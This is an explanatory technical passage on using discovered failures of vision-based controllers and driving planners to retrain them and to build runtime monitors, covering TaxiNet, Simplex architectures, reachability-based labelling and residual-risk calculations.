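If condition *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of real operation, its errors count *r*ₖ/*p*ₖ times as much in training as in operation. This ratio was 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, for the area around the crossing and 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, for the long middle stretch. In training, an error near the crossing therefore counted ten times as much as an equally large error in the middle of the runway, and the network improved where errors counted more.

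### When extra failures make a network worse

In a separate experiment, the team took the network that met the requirement in 82% of runs, added 20% more images to its existing training set, and trained it further. Extra images of random conditions raised the share to 85%. Images drawn from a failure distribution, which cross-entropy sampling had learned in about 1,200 runs, left it at 82%. Images from the area around the crossing lowered it to 73%.

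Adding the same number of ordinary images instead would have gained three percentage points. Without that comparison, the learned failure distribution would seem to have done no harm. A developer needs the comparison to know whether failures are worth adding, because more data of almost any kind can improve a network.

The 73% result is a regression, a loss of performance in conditions the network handled before. The extra images came from a 200 m stretch and raised its share of the training set from about 10% to 25%. Only a tenth of the test runs start in that stretch, and the network already performed badly around the crossing. Much of the nine-point loss must therefore have come from the rest of the runway.

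The reason the two sets of failures gave such different results is less clear. About 95% of the learned failure distribution also lay within roughly 200 m of the crossing, yet the network trained on it did nine points better than the one trained on crossing images alone. Training on a narrower set may do more damage, but the study reports only one result for each kind of data, and training the same network twice can give different results. The crossing also lacks the markings that guide the network elsewhere, so the network trained only on crossing images may have learned cues that misled it on the rest of the runway, though nobody tested this.

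The experiment shows that adding failures to the training data without checking the whole operating domain is risky, even when the failures are real and correctly labelled. It is too small to show that failures are bad training data.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

TaxiNet's training treated errors of equal size as equally bad, but in operation an error can be harmless or catastrophic depending on how the controller responds. Corso, Katz and colleagues therefore train perception networks to avoid the errors that most endanger the whole system (*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, 2022).

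They illustrate this with a network that estimates a pendulum's angle from camera images and a controller that uses the estimate to try to keep the pendulum upright. Suppose the pendulum leans 0.2 radians to the right. If the network estimates 0.4, the controller still pushes the pendulum left. If the network estimates 0, the controller does nothing and the pendulum keeps falling. Both errors are 0.2 radians, so an ordinary loss function penalises them equally.

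Let *s* be the true state, *ŝ* the network's estimate and *ε* = *ŝ* − *s* the error. The risk function *ρ*(*s*, *ε*) measures the future cost, such as the cost of a collision, that follows from making error *ε* in state *s*. The modified loss function is:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(s,\hat{s}) = \mathcal{L}(s,\hat{s}) + \lambda\,\rho(s,\hat{s}-s)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss, which pushes all errors towards zero. The second penalises the risk of the error, weighted by *λ*. When some error is unavoidable, for example because the image is blurred, the combined loss steers the network towards a less risky one.

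Calculating *ρ* requires no images. A simple random model of errors replaces the camera and the network, and dynamic programming works backwards through the possible future states to find how likely each cost is. Because a real network may make different errors from those in the model, the method can use the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%, instead of the average over all of them.

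The same function helps developers decide which training examples to generate. Corso and colleagues give each state the weight:

$$w(s) = \max_{\epsilon}\,\rho(s,\epsilon) - \rho(s,0)$$

The weight is the difference between the risk with the worst possible error and the risk with no error. Training examples are then generated in proportion to this weight.

Suppose a network uses camera images to detect approaching aircraft (the figures here are invented). When another aircraft is far away, missing it raises the collision risk only from 1% to 2%, because the network will have more chances to detect it. The weight is this increase in risk, 0.01. When there is just enough time to avoid a collision, missing the aircraft raises the risk from 10% to 60%, so the weight is 0.5. A few seconds later, a collision is almost certain whether or not the network detects the aircraft, so the weight is close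 to zero. The network would get 50 times as many examples of the second situation as of the first, and hardly any of the third.

Corso and colleagues tested the method on such a system, which detects other aircraft in camera images and then climbs or descends to avoid them. The risk depends on a yes-or-no decision, which gives training no gradual signal to follow, so they used the network's confidence *p̂* that an aircraft is present:

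$$\rho(s,\hat{p}) = \hat{p}\,\rho(s,\text{detected}) + (1-\hat{p})\,\rho(s,\text{missed})$$

The more a detection matters in a given state, the more strongly this term pushes the network to be confident.

The researchers simulated 1,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision (within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically) without a manoeuvre. They trained each version of the detector three times. Choosing the training images by weight reduced near-collisions by 33% compared with drawing images evenly from the camera's field of view. The modified loss function alone gave only a slight improvement. Using both reduced near-collisions by 37%.

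Most of the benefit therefore came from the choice of images. Unlike the crossing images in the TaxiNet experiment, these came from situations where a correct answer could still change the outcome. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this difference explains the better result, but it is a sensible reason to favor such images for retraining.

The 37% figure applies to simulated aircraft flying in straight lines on a collision course. The method counts only missed aircraft as dangerous and treats false alarms as an efficiency problem. A detector can therefore lower its calculated risk partly by reporting aircraft more readily, which would cause more unnecessary manoeuvres in ordinary flight. The risk function also depends on the controller, so developers would have to recalculate it if they changed how the aircraft responds.

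### Teaching a driving planner what it should have done

A simulator can supply the correct answer for a perception network, such as the position of a car or a runway. For a planner, which decides where the vehicle goes, there may be several good answers. If another car cuts in, braking and swerving might both work. Developers have to calculate a good response to each failure before the planner can learn from it.

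Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, retrained two end-to-end planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, on discovered failures. They tested the planners on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark that reconstructs recorded street scenes and places a stationary, oncoming or crossing car in the vehicle's way. In about 96% of the collisions, the planner had detected the other car, so the team left perception unchanged and retrained only the layers that choose the path.

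The planners take video as input, so each trial in a search for failures would have required rendering a new video. The team estimates that searching with the real planner would have taken about 4,300 hours on a graphics processor. They instead searched with a substitute, built from a copy of the planner's path-choosing layers and a small network that fed those layers the true positions of nearby cars. This search took about 30 hours per planner, plus 70 hours to render the chosen scenes.

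The search adjusted the acceleration and steering of one hostile car to bring it into the planner's path. It sorted the attacks by timing and angle of approach so that it would not keep finding the same one. For each attack, a separate program then looked for an escape path that would keep the planner's car on the road and clear of everyone else, and this path became the label. The final training set contained 50 scenes aimed at the planner, each repeated eight times, which made up about 14% of the data, and the rest was ordinary driving.

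The team compared these scenes with several alternatives, using the same number of scenes and averaging over three training runs.

| Extra training scenes | SparseDrive collision rate | DiffusionDrive collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovering from small deviations, with no hostile car | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming cars | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Hostile cars aimed at no particular planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
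| Hostile cars aimed at the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Hostile cars aimed at this planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Each planner improved most when retrained on scenes designed to attack it. DiffusionDrive improved by 18.3 percentage points when retrained on its own scenes, but by only 6.7 points when retrained on SparseDrive's. SparseDrive improved by 15.8 points with its own scenes and 12.3 with DiffusionDrive's. The two planners also had different weaknesses. Almost all the attacks on DiffusionDrive were cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and cars braking in front of it. Two planners are too few to show which of these patterns is typical.

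Better labels accounted for part of the gain. On the same scripted scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 34.3% with labels from a learned model of driving paths, 33.1% when the label was always full braking, and 30.8% with the calculated escapes. Replacing the scripted scenes with scenes aimed at the planner then lowered the rate to 19.2%. Poor labels may also explain why untargeted attacks didn't help DiffusionDrive. The labels for those scenes came from recorded drives in which the car didn't react to the attacker, so they didn't teach the planner how to avoid the danger.

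The substitute missed almost half of the real planner's collisions on recorded data, and the real planners crashed in only 32 and 26 of the 50 scenes meant to make them crash. The scenes without a crash may still have been useful, because the calculated escapes kept a larger distance from the other car.

The retrained planners did about as well as before on recordings of ordinary driving, with planned paths slightly further from the human driver's and nearly the same collision rates. But this was an open-loop test, in which the planner's choices don't affect what happens next, so it could not show whether small errors build up over a drive. The evidence that retraining reduced collisions in dangerous scenes is stronger than the evidence that it did no harm elsewhere.

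### Why the same data can help one planner and not another

Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, also used generated collisions to retrain two planners and tested them on NeuroNCAP. Their program takes a recorded street scene, moves one of the cars onto a collision course and calculates a swerve or a stop that would avoid the collision. They did not tailor the scenes to a particular planner. For training, they mixed 100 generated scenes with 100 ordinary ones.

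SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. For the other planner, UniAD, it fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. UniAD hit stationary cars less often but hit oncoming and crossing cars slightly more often.

These figures are not comparable with those of Seyam and colleagues. Both studies used NeuroNCAP, but the unmodified SparseDrive had a collision rate of 28.0% in one and 52.7% in the other, so the tests must have differed. Only the changes within each study are informative.

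UniAD had seemed to learn very well in an open-loop test on 20 new critical scenes, where the distance between its planned position after three seconds and the calculated escape fell from 16.8 m to 2.0 m. SparseDrive's distance rose slightly, from 2.0 m to 2.4 m, yet SparseDrive was the one that avoided far more collisions in the closed-loop test. A planner may copy the right path when it starts in the right position, but fail once its own earlier choices have put it somewhere else. It may also find a good escape that differs from the label. Developers who judge retraining by how closely a planner matches its labels could therefore choose the wrong version.

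Theocharous and colleagues hypothesize that the difference between the planners comes from how they represent paths. SparseDrive chooses from a list of 18 typical path shapes and adjusts them, and the team added nine evasive ones. UniAD has no such list, so it had to learn evasive driving entirely by changing its weights. When the team tested the longer list without retraining, SparseDrive's collision rate rose to 57.0%, so the list was not enough by itself.

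The final SparseDrive figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The team trained for five passes through the data but reported the version after the second, because closed-loop performance peaked there and then declined. NeuroNCAP was the study's only closed-loop benchmark, so the team seems to have used it both to help choose the version and to evaluate it. The decline also suggests that more training on critical scenes can undo some of the benefit. Ordinary driving also got worse after retraining, with SparseDrive's average distance from the human driver's path after three seconds growing from 0.95 m to 1.62 m on recorded drives.

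### Removing crashes that no driver could avoid

A search for collisions tends to find unavoidable crashes, which are poor training data. Developers can't use them to train the planner on correct paths, because no correct path exists. With reinforcement learning, every action leads to the same crash and the same penalty, so the planner can't learn which action is better. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) note in *From Attacks to Curricula* that such training can make a planner overly cautious, since the only way to avoid the penalty is to stay out of traffic situations where the crash could happen.

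Under the AlignADV method, a scene is solvable if at least one way of driving gets through it safely. Nobody can try every way of driving, so a rule-based expert driver attempts the scenes. Its results are used to train the scene generator to favor attacks that the expert could survive. In testing, the number of unsolvable scenes fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4% to 0.1%. The remaining scenes were just as dangerous by one common measure, the shortest time to collision, which still averaged about 0.58 seconds.

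The team then trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning in reconstructed traffic. The table gives the average crash rate and its spread across training runs.

| Training scenes | Crash rate in normal traffic | Crash rate with hostile cars |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% ± 2.7 | 40.3% ± 1.5 |
| With unrestricted attacks | 16.0% ± 1.3 | 35.8% ± 2.0 |
| With almost only solvable attacks | 14.8% ± 2.6 | 33.3% ± 1.3 |
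| With solvable attacks, chosen to match the policy's current weaknesses | 11.8% ± 1.8 | 31.4% ± 3.5 |

In normal traffic, the gain from removing unsolvable scenes is smaller than the spread between training runs, so it could be due to chance. A small effect is plausible, since only one scene in 25 was unsolvable. The method did shorten training, as the policy needed about 27% fewer steps to bring its crash rate in normal traffic below 16%.

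The filter becomes more important when developers concentrate training on the hardest scenes, as in the last row of the table. Every 25,000 steps, a second network predicts the probability *p̂* that the current policy will succeed in each scene, and training then selects scenes in proportion to 1 − *p̂*. A scene with a predicted success of 20% appears eight times as often as one with 90%. An unsolvable scene would always have a predicted success near zero, so training would keep selecting it without improving the policy.

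Developers also have to decide what counts as avoidable. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, use the physical limits of the vehicles. If two cars drive straight at each other at speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂, and can brake at rates *a*₁ and *a*₂, they need at least this distance to stop:

$$d = \frac{v_1^2}{2a_1} + \frac{v_2^2}{2a_2}$$

If two cars are each travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and brake at 8 m/s², their combined stopping distance is about 28 m. If the gap between them is shorter, the method checks whether a car could still move far enough sideways in the time left. It treats a collision as unavoidable only if neither braking nor steering would prevent it.

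This calculation assumes that the cars react instantly, which no real system does. Seyam and colleagues allow one second before the car reacts and require it to pass the attacker at a distance of at least 4 m. They rejected 15% of their attacks under this stricter standard. The expert driver in AlignADV reacts to the exact future positions of the other cars, so it may survive scenes that a car without that knowledge could not.

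A scene that is useless for training may still matter to an assessor. If a car drives so fast past a blind junction that a collision becomes unavoidable, the mistake happened before the scene began. Before discarding the scene, developers should check whether a different choice a few seconds earlier would have prevented the collision.

### Testing the retrained system

A retrained network should handle the examples it learned from, so testing it on them can't show whether it has learned anything general, and testing it on slightly altered copies is little better. Theocharous and colleagues generated several dangerous scenes from the same recorded street, so they put all the scenes from any one street in either the training set or the test set. They also tested the planners on scenes made with different rendering software from the training scenes, in case the planners had learned to recognise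 the original software's visual quirks.

For each of eight traffic situations, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, Ruan and colleagues retrained a driving policy on eight routes and tested it on two others. Its average collision rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, compared with 13.4% when the training scenes came from ChatScene, an earlier generator. This shows that a policy can apply what it has learned about a known kind of danger to new roads. However, the team retrained the policy separately for each situation, and its input was only four numbers, such as speed and whether a vehicle was in front. The result therefore doesn't show that one policy could learn all eight situations at once without getting worse at some of them.

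The choice of generator also mattered more in some situations than the average suggests. After training on ScenePilot's scenes, the policy crashed in 12.5% of lane changes, compared with 55% after training on ChatScene's. But when there was an obstacle on a straight road, it crashed more often after training on ScenePilot's scenes (20%) than on ChatScene's (5%).

Developers usually keep old failures as regression tests, but a new weakness can appear outside the area the old search covered, so they need to run the search again on the new network. Fremont and colleagues completed only one round with TaxiNet and left further rounds to future work. Planners may also need newly generated attacks, because attacks aimed at the old version may not exploit the new version's weaknesses.

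A new search still can't show whether the system has become safer overall. Suppose a car fails half the time in a situation that makes up 0.1% of its driving, and once in 10,000 runs everywhere else, for a total failure probability of about 6 in 10,000. Retraining then cuts failures in the rare situation from 50% to 10% but raises the failure rate elsewhere to 6 in 10,000. The total is now about 7 in 10,000, so the car is less safe. A random test of 2,000 runs would have about a 30% chance of showing no failures before retraining and a 25% chance afterwards, a difference too small to reveal the change.

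## How are discovered failures used to build a runtime monitor?

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and use its failures to build a runtime monitor. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to a safer fallback behaviour, such as slowing to a stop, ideally before the model's mistakes cause harm.

### The Simplex architecture

A common design for such systems is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, according to Crenshaw (2008). It has four parts:

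- The main system does the normal work. It can be a neural network that nobody has fully verified.
- The fallback is a simpler controller that engineers can verify.
- The monitor checks whether the main system can safely stay in control.
- The switch passes on the commands of either the main system or the fallback.

The fallback only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. It doesn't have to do the main system's job. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up.

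The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still help. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from that state onward. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 5 m/s and can brake at 2.5 m/s². It needs 5 m to stop, so it can recover from any distance greater than that. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel 0.5 m between checks, so the monitor has to raise the alarm at 5.5 m.

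In the traditional design, engineers prove in advance that the fallback is safe, and the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. Later versions relax both rules. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the advance proof, which allows the fallback to be a neural network. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the main system regains control after an emergency and is also retrained during operation. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also returns control once the system is safe and stable.

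The robot's monitor needs only the distance to the wall and the speed. A camera-based system is harder to monitor because the network's estimate of its position may be wrong. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers can usually say what the system must do, but don't fully know under which conditions the network will let it do so. Stress tests can reveal some of these conditions, and how developers use them depends on the kind of monitor.

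| Kind of monitor | What it checks during operation | What stress tests contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on measurable conditions | Weather, time of day, place and similar facts | The limits beyond which the system tends to fail |
| Detector of unfamiliar or uncertain inputs | How unusual an input is, or how uncertain the model is about it | The score at which to raise an alarm |
| Failure classifier | Raw inputs, such as camera images | Labelled examples of failing and safe cases |

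### Rules on measurable conditions

Torfah and colleagues built a rule-based monitor for Boeing's TaxiNet from 500 simulations. The aircraft had to come within 2.5 m of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. The team recorded the conditions at every time step. To label them, they skipped the next five steps, to leave time for a switch, and checked whether the aircraft met the requirement in at least eight of the following ten. They chose this threshold to ignore brief deviations from which the aircraft recovered.

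A learning algorithm turned the labelled data into a decision tree, a series of simple questions such as whether it is past noon and whether the sky is clear. The tree used only information that the team considered reliable. The team left out the camera images and the network's estimates because the monitor was supposed to check those.

The first version of the tree used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, which matches the shadow problem that Fremont and colleagues had found manually. But even with the monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markings 1,000 feet along it, where a long stretch of black skid marks covers the centreline. The time and weather are the same on this stretch as on either side of it, so no rule based on them could have picked it out.

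The team then added information about skid marks over the previous ten time steps. The new monitor raised an alarm after ten steps on skid marks, and a simple program standing in for a human pilot steered the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet resumed control once the aircraft had passed the marks. On a real aircraft, this information would have to come from a source other than the network, such as a recent survey of the runway.

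The data limits how precise a rule can be. If developers divide the day into 16 periods and distinguish six types of cloud, four levels of rain and eight starting positions, they get 3,072 combinations. Five hundred simulations cover at most a sixth of these, and the tree fills the gaps by treating neighbouring conditions alike. Two runs can also end differently under the same recorded conditions. Developers can label both as failures, which produces more alarms, or average the results.

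A further stress test can show where the rules are wrong. Torfah and colleagues describe a loop in which a program proposes a monitor, simulates the system with and without it, and looks for missed failures and false alarms. The program then uses these counterexamples to propose a better monitor. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) uses counterexamples in this way to learn monitors that predict, from a sequence of observations, whether a system is about to leave its operating domain. The paper tests the approach on automated driving.

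### Detectors of unfamiliar or uncertain inputs

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from the training data. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021), a survey of monitors for robots, describes a design that records the patterns of activity inside the network during training, then compares each new pattern with them during operation. Other detectors estimate the model's uncertainty, commonly by training several networks for the same task and measuring how much their answers differ.

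Developers can build both types without any failure examples, but they still need to decide which score should trigger an alarm. Suppose a stress test has produced 100 images that led to failure. To catch 95 of them, the developers set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 100 scores. They then check how many harmless images score at least as high. If only 1% do, the threshold may be practical. If 40% do, the detector can't separate the two groups well, and moving the threshold would only reduce false alarms by missing more failures, or the reverse.

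Such an overlap is likely when unfamiliar inputs are not the ones that cause failures. A network may estimate the aircraft's position correctly despite a type of cloud it has never seen, and may fail on an image much like those in its training set. Uncertainty has a similar weakness. Rahman and colleagues note that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence when inputs differ from their training data.

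A related type of monitor looks for contradictions. If a car's laser sensor detects an obstacle and its camera system doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) run many such comparisons and look for the smallest set of faults that would explain all the disagreements. They used known failures as test cases, recreating several realistic ones in a driving simulator, with Baidu's Apollo software in control, to test whether the monitor would give enough warning to stop the car.

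### Classifiers trained on failures

A failure classifier is a second model that learns from examples to predict when the main system will fail. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) built an early one for a drone that flew through a dense forest on a safety tether. The drone used a single camera to judge which possible flight paths were free of trees.

The team also mounted a stereo camera, which measures depth more reliably, to label the images without marking hours of video by hand. Each image's label was the share of paths that the single-camera system had judged correctly, taking the stereo camera's result as the truth. The classifier learned to predict failure from the images and the apparent motion between them. When its failure score rose above 0.5, the drone moved sideways, up or down for three seconds at a time. It did so without rotating, because sudden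 rotation was known to cause bad depth estimates. It resumed normal flight when the score fell.

These model-level labels describe how well the drone perceived its surroundings, but a misjudged path does no harm if the drone never takes it. To label images by what happens to the whole system, developers have to work out the outcome of each situation.

### Finding every state that leads off the runway

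*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) uses discovered failures to build a runtime monitor for a version of the TaxiNet task. A simulated Cessna 208B taxied at 5 m/s, and a run counted as a failure only if the aircraft left the runway.

The labels came from a backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft will leave the runway within a given time, here 8 seconds. A state *s* consists of the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its distance along the runway and its heading. Let *s*(*τ*) be the state *τ* seconds later, with the network and controller in charge, and let *d* be the distance to the nearest runway edge, counted as negative once the aircraft is off the runway. Then:

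$$V(s) = \min_{0 \le \tau \le 8} d\big(s(\tau)\big), \qquad \text{tube} = \{\, s : V(s) \le 0 \,\}$$

*V* is the smallest margin during the 8 seconds, similar to the robustness score used to guide a search for failures. If the aircraft gets within 2 m of the edge but no closer, *V* is 2 and the starting state is outside the tube. If it goes at most half a metre off the runway, *V* is −0.5 and the starting state is inside the tube.

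Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, had already worked out how to calculate the tube for a system that steers by camera:

1. Divide a 150 m stretch of runway into a grid of states, with 101 values for each of the three quantities. This gives about 1.03 million states.
2. For each state, render the image that the camera would record there, run the network on it and store the resulting steering command.
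3. Use the stored commands and the equations of motion to calculate *V* for every state, working backwards in time with dynamic programming.

The method searches over three numbers instead of the 216,000 values in each camera image. It also covers the whole grid, so it can find failures that random simulations would probably miss. It can still miss narrow failure regions that lie between grid points, and adding two more quantities at the same resolution would require over 10 billion states.

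Chakraborty and Bansal also calculated the tube for an aircraft whose network always estimates its state perfectly. This tube was smaller but not empty, since an aircraft that starts close to the edge and points away from the centreline may still leave the runway. The difference between the two tubes shows which failures come from the network. Many of these were near the runway's edges, where the camera sees little of the runway if the aircraft faces outwards.

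### Training the TaxiNet monitor

The images change with the light and the surroundings, and so do the network's mistakes. Gupta and colleagues therefore calculated 12 tubes, one for each combination of three runways, two times of day (9 am and 9 pm) and two cloud conditions (clear and overcast). They then drew 20,000 random states for each combination and rendered the image at each one. They labelled an image unsafe if its state lay inside the tube and safe otherwise. This produced 240,000 labelled images without anyone having to inspect them.

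The monitor is EfficientNet-B0, a standard image-recognition network already trained on ordinary photographs. The team replaced its last layer with one that gives the probability that an image is unsafe, then trained it for about an hour on one graphics card. During operation, the monitor receives only the current camera image, because the tube for a new place or time would be unknown.

Gupta and colleagues tested the monitor at 5 pm on the three runways from the training set and at two new airports, San Francisco and Newark, again with clear and overcast skies. They also calculated tubes for these conditions, but used them only to check the monitor's output. Recall, the share of unsafe images that the monitor flagged, ranged from 90.3% at San Francisco to 97.4% at Atlanta. Recall at Newark was higher than on two of the three training runways.

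Some of the flagged images showed runway markings that the network mistook for the centreline. Others showed the edge of the runway close to the aircraft. In one of these cases, the monitor flagged a view by day but correctly accepted the same view at night, when lights along the runway helped the network estimate the aircraft's position. The monitor learned which visible features were associated with the aircraft leaving the runway. Its training labels recorded only whether the aircraft would do so, and nobody had written a rule about markings or lights.

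The fallback lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image, and normal taxiing resumes at the first image that the monitor classifies as safe. The complete system processed 25 images per second. At that rate, stopping from 5 m/s would take 20 seconds and 50 m, so the fallback works too slowly for an emergency stop. It can still help before the aircraft stops, since a slower aircraft has more time to correct its course. A slower aircraft also turns more tightly, because a steering command in the simulation turns it at the same rate at any speed.

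For one test case at Grant County airport in Washington State, the team recalculated the tube with the monitor and fallback included. The share of states that led off the runway fell from 25.75% to 18.24%, a reduction of about 29%. These shares are not failure probabilities, because they count all states in the grid equally, including many where an aircraft in normal operation would seldom be, near the runway's edge and pointing up to 28° away from the centreline. If the new calculation also stopped after 8 seconds, it may have counted some aircraft as safe that were only leaving the runway more slowly.

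The system is laid out like a Simplex architecture but lacks its guarantees, because the monitor is itself a neural network and the fallback can't save the aircraft from every state in which the monitor raises an alarm. Gupta and colleagues leave the design of better fallbacks to future work. They also tried using the unsafe images to retrain the taxiing network, but report only preliminary results.

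### Why prediction errors make poor labels

Calculating a tube takes over a million rendered images for each set of conditions. Labelling an image takes much less computation if we compare the network's estimate with the aircraft's true position, which the simulator provides, and call the image unsafe if the error is above a threshold. Gupta and colleagues compared these labels with those from the tube.

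The two kinds of label often disagreed. In some states the network made a large error but the aircraft stayed on the runway, while in others the error was small enough to pass but the aircraft eventually left the runway. A monitor trained on labels based on the network's error would learn to slow the aircraft unnecessarily in the first case and not to intervene in the second.

As in the pendulum example of Corso and colleagues, the harm from an estimation error depends on how the controller responds. An aircraft left of the centreline still turns right if the network overestimates its distance from the line. But if the aircraft is close to the left edge and pointing outwards, and the network slightly underestimates the angle, the aircraft turns back a little too weakly and has no room left to correct the mistake.

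Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Raising it removes some harmless states but misses more small, dangerous errors, and lowering it does the opposite. Gupta and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.3 and 0.6, and the labels were misleading at both.

They also tested disagreement between networks as a warning sign. They trained five versions of the taxiing network from different random starting weights and flagged a state when the variance of the five estimates exceeded a threshold. In some dangerous states, all five gave similar wrong estimates. In some states near the middle of the range, they disagreed although the aircraft was safe. Networks that learn the same task in the same way can easily make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

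The comparison gives good reason to label by outcome, at least for this aircraft, but it relies on maps of the labels and a few example paths. The team reports that a monitor trained on error labels had the same problems, but gives no figures. The ensemble was also at a disadvantage because it had no failure data to learn from, while the classifier had 240,000 labelled images. Labels based on the tube have the drawback of applying to only one combination of network, controller and speed.

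### Learning from failed robot runs

Nobody can calculate a reachable tube for a robot folding a shirt, because there are too many possible states. Recent monitors for robot arms instead learn from complete runs labelled only as successes or failures. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to monitor policies, the neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements.

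A failed run usually begins normally, so it would be misleading to label all its images as failures. Liu and colleagues instead let the label rise steadily over the run. If a run has *T* images, numbered from 0, the label for image *t* is:

$$y_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run succeeded} \\[2pt] \dfrac{t}{T-1} & \text{if the run failed} \end{cases}$$

In a failed run with 101 images, the labels rise from 0 for the first image to 0.5 for the middle one and 1 for the last. These labels only roughly estimate the risk. If the robot dropped a plate at image 20, failure was already certain, but the label is still 0.2. A reachable tube would mark the point at which failure became certain. Even so, the rising labels worked better in the team's tests than labeling every image in a failed run as a failure.

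ReAP uses these labels to train a detector that estimates the current risk from the camera images. A second network predicts how the robot's next planned movements will change the detector's internal summary of the scene, and the detector estimates the risk of the predicted scene. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm before the robot makes a risky movement.

Liu and colleagues set the alarm thresholds using only successful runs. They kept 20 to 50 of these out of training and chose thresholds that would allow a given rate of false alarms, between 5% and 25%. The thresholds could change during a run, because even a successful run may look riskier at some moments than at others. This method limits false alarms but can't guarantee that the monitor will catch any particular share of failures, so the team had to measure that share on separate runs.

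Other recent methods use failed runs differently. According to Liu and colleagues, SAFE (2025) learns from a policy's internal signals and the outcomes of its runs. Foresight (2026) starts with a network already trained on general video, then trains a failure detector on the outcomes of robot runs. ContactGuard (2026) first uses unlabelled robot recordings to learn how scenes change. It needs labels only to train a simple final classifier on short clips of grasps. Just before the gripper touches the object, this classifier predicts whether the grasp will fail.

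ReAP collected failures by letting the policies attempt their tasks. For one set of simulated household tasks, the team trained the monitor on 300 runs of a policy that succeeded 53.6% of the time, which would give about 140 failures. For real-robot tasks, such as stacking plates, they used 40 to 200 training runs. The robot did not respond to the alarms during the real-robot tests, so those tests measured how well the monitor predicted failures but not whether a fallback could have prevented them.

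Collecting failures this way works only while a system fails often. If failures are rare, developers would need a directed search to find enough examples to train a monitor.

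## How far can a runtime monitor be relied on?

A system with a monitor still fails if the monitor misses the danger, raises the alarm too late or hands over to a fallback that can't handle it. Developers therefore have to test the monitor and the fallback as safety functions in their own right.

### Residual risk with a monitor

Let *p* be the probability that a run would fail without the monitor. The detection rate *d* is the share of those failures for which the monitor raises an alarm in time. The fallback success rate *f* is the share of the detected failures that the fallback then prevents. The residual failure probability is:

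$$P_{\text{residual}} = p\,(1 - d f)$$

Suppose a system would fail in 1 run out of 1,000. If the monitor detects 92% of the failures and the fallback prevents 95% of those detected, together they prevent 0.92 × 0.95 = 87.4% of failures, which leaves a failure probability of 0.000126 per run. A perfect monitor with the same fallback would still leave 0.00005.

Both rates have to come from runs that would otherwise have failed. A fallback that stops an aircraft safely in 95% of ordinary taxi runs may do much worse when the aircraft is already heading for the runway's edge.

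The detection rate also depends on which failures the developers tested. Suppose the monitor detects 92% of stress-test failures, but 30% of real failures are of a type the stress tests never produced, and the monitor detects only 40% of those. The overall detection rate is then 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 76.4%. The residual failure probability rises to about 0.00027, more than twice the first estimate.

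In the TaxiNet system, the fallback was weaker than the monitor. At Grant County airport, Gupta and colleagues found that the monitor flagged about 92% of unsafe images, but the monitor and fallback together removed only 29% of the states that led off the runway. If the monitor also caught 92% of failures in time, the formula gives a fallback success rate of about 32%, so even a perfect monitor with the same fallback would have removed only about a third of those states. This estimate is rough because the 92% applies to single images, not whole runs.

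### The cost of false alarms

At 25 images a second, a 30-second run contains 750 images, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per image would raise 7.5 false alarms per run on average. If the errors were independent, only about 1 run in 1,900 would have no false alarms, and limiting false alarms to 1% of runs would require a rate of about 1 in 75,000 images.

In practice, neighbouring images look alike, so false alarms tend to cluster. The average is still 7.5 false alarms per run, but more runs have none. Developers can make the system wait for several alarms in a row before it switches. This helps less when false alarms cluster, and it delays the response to every true alarm.

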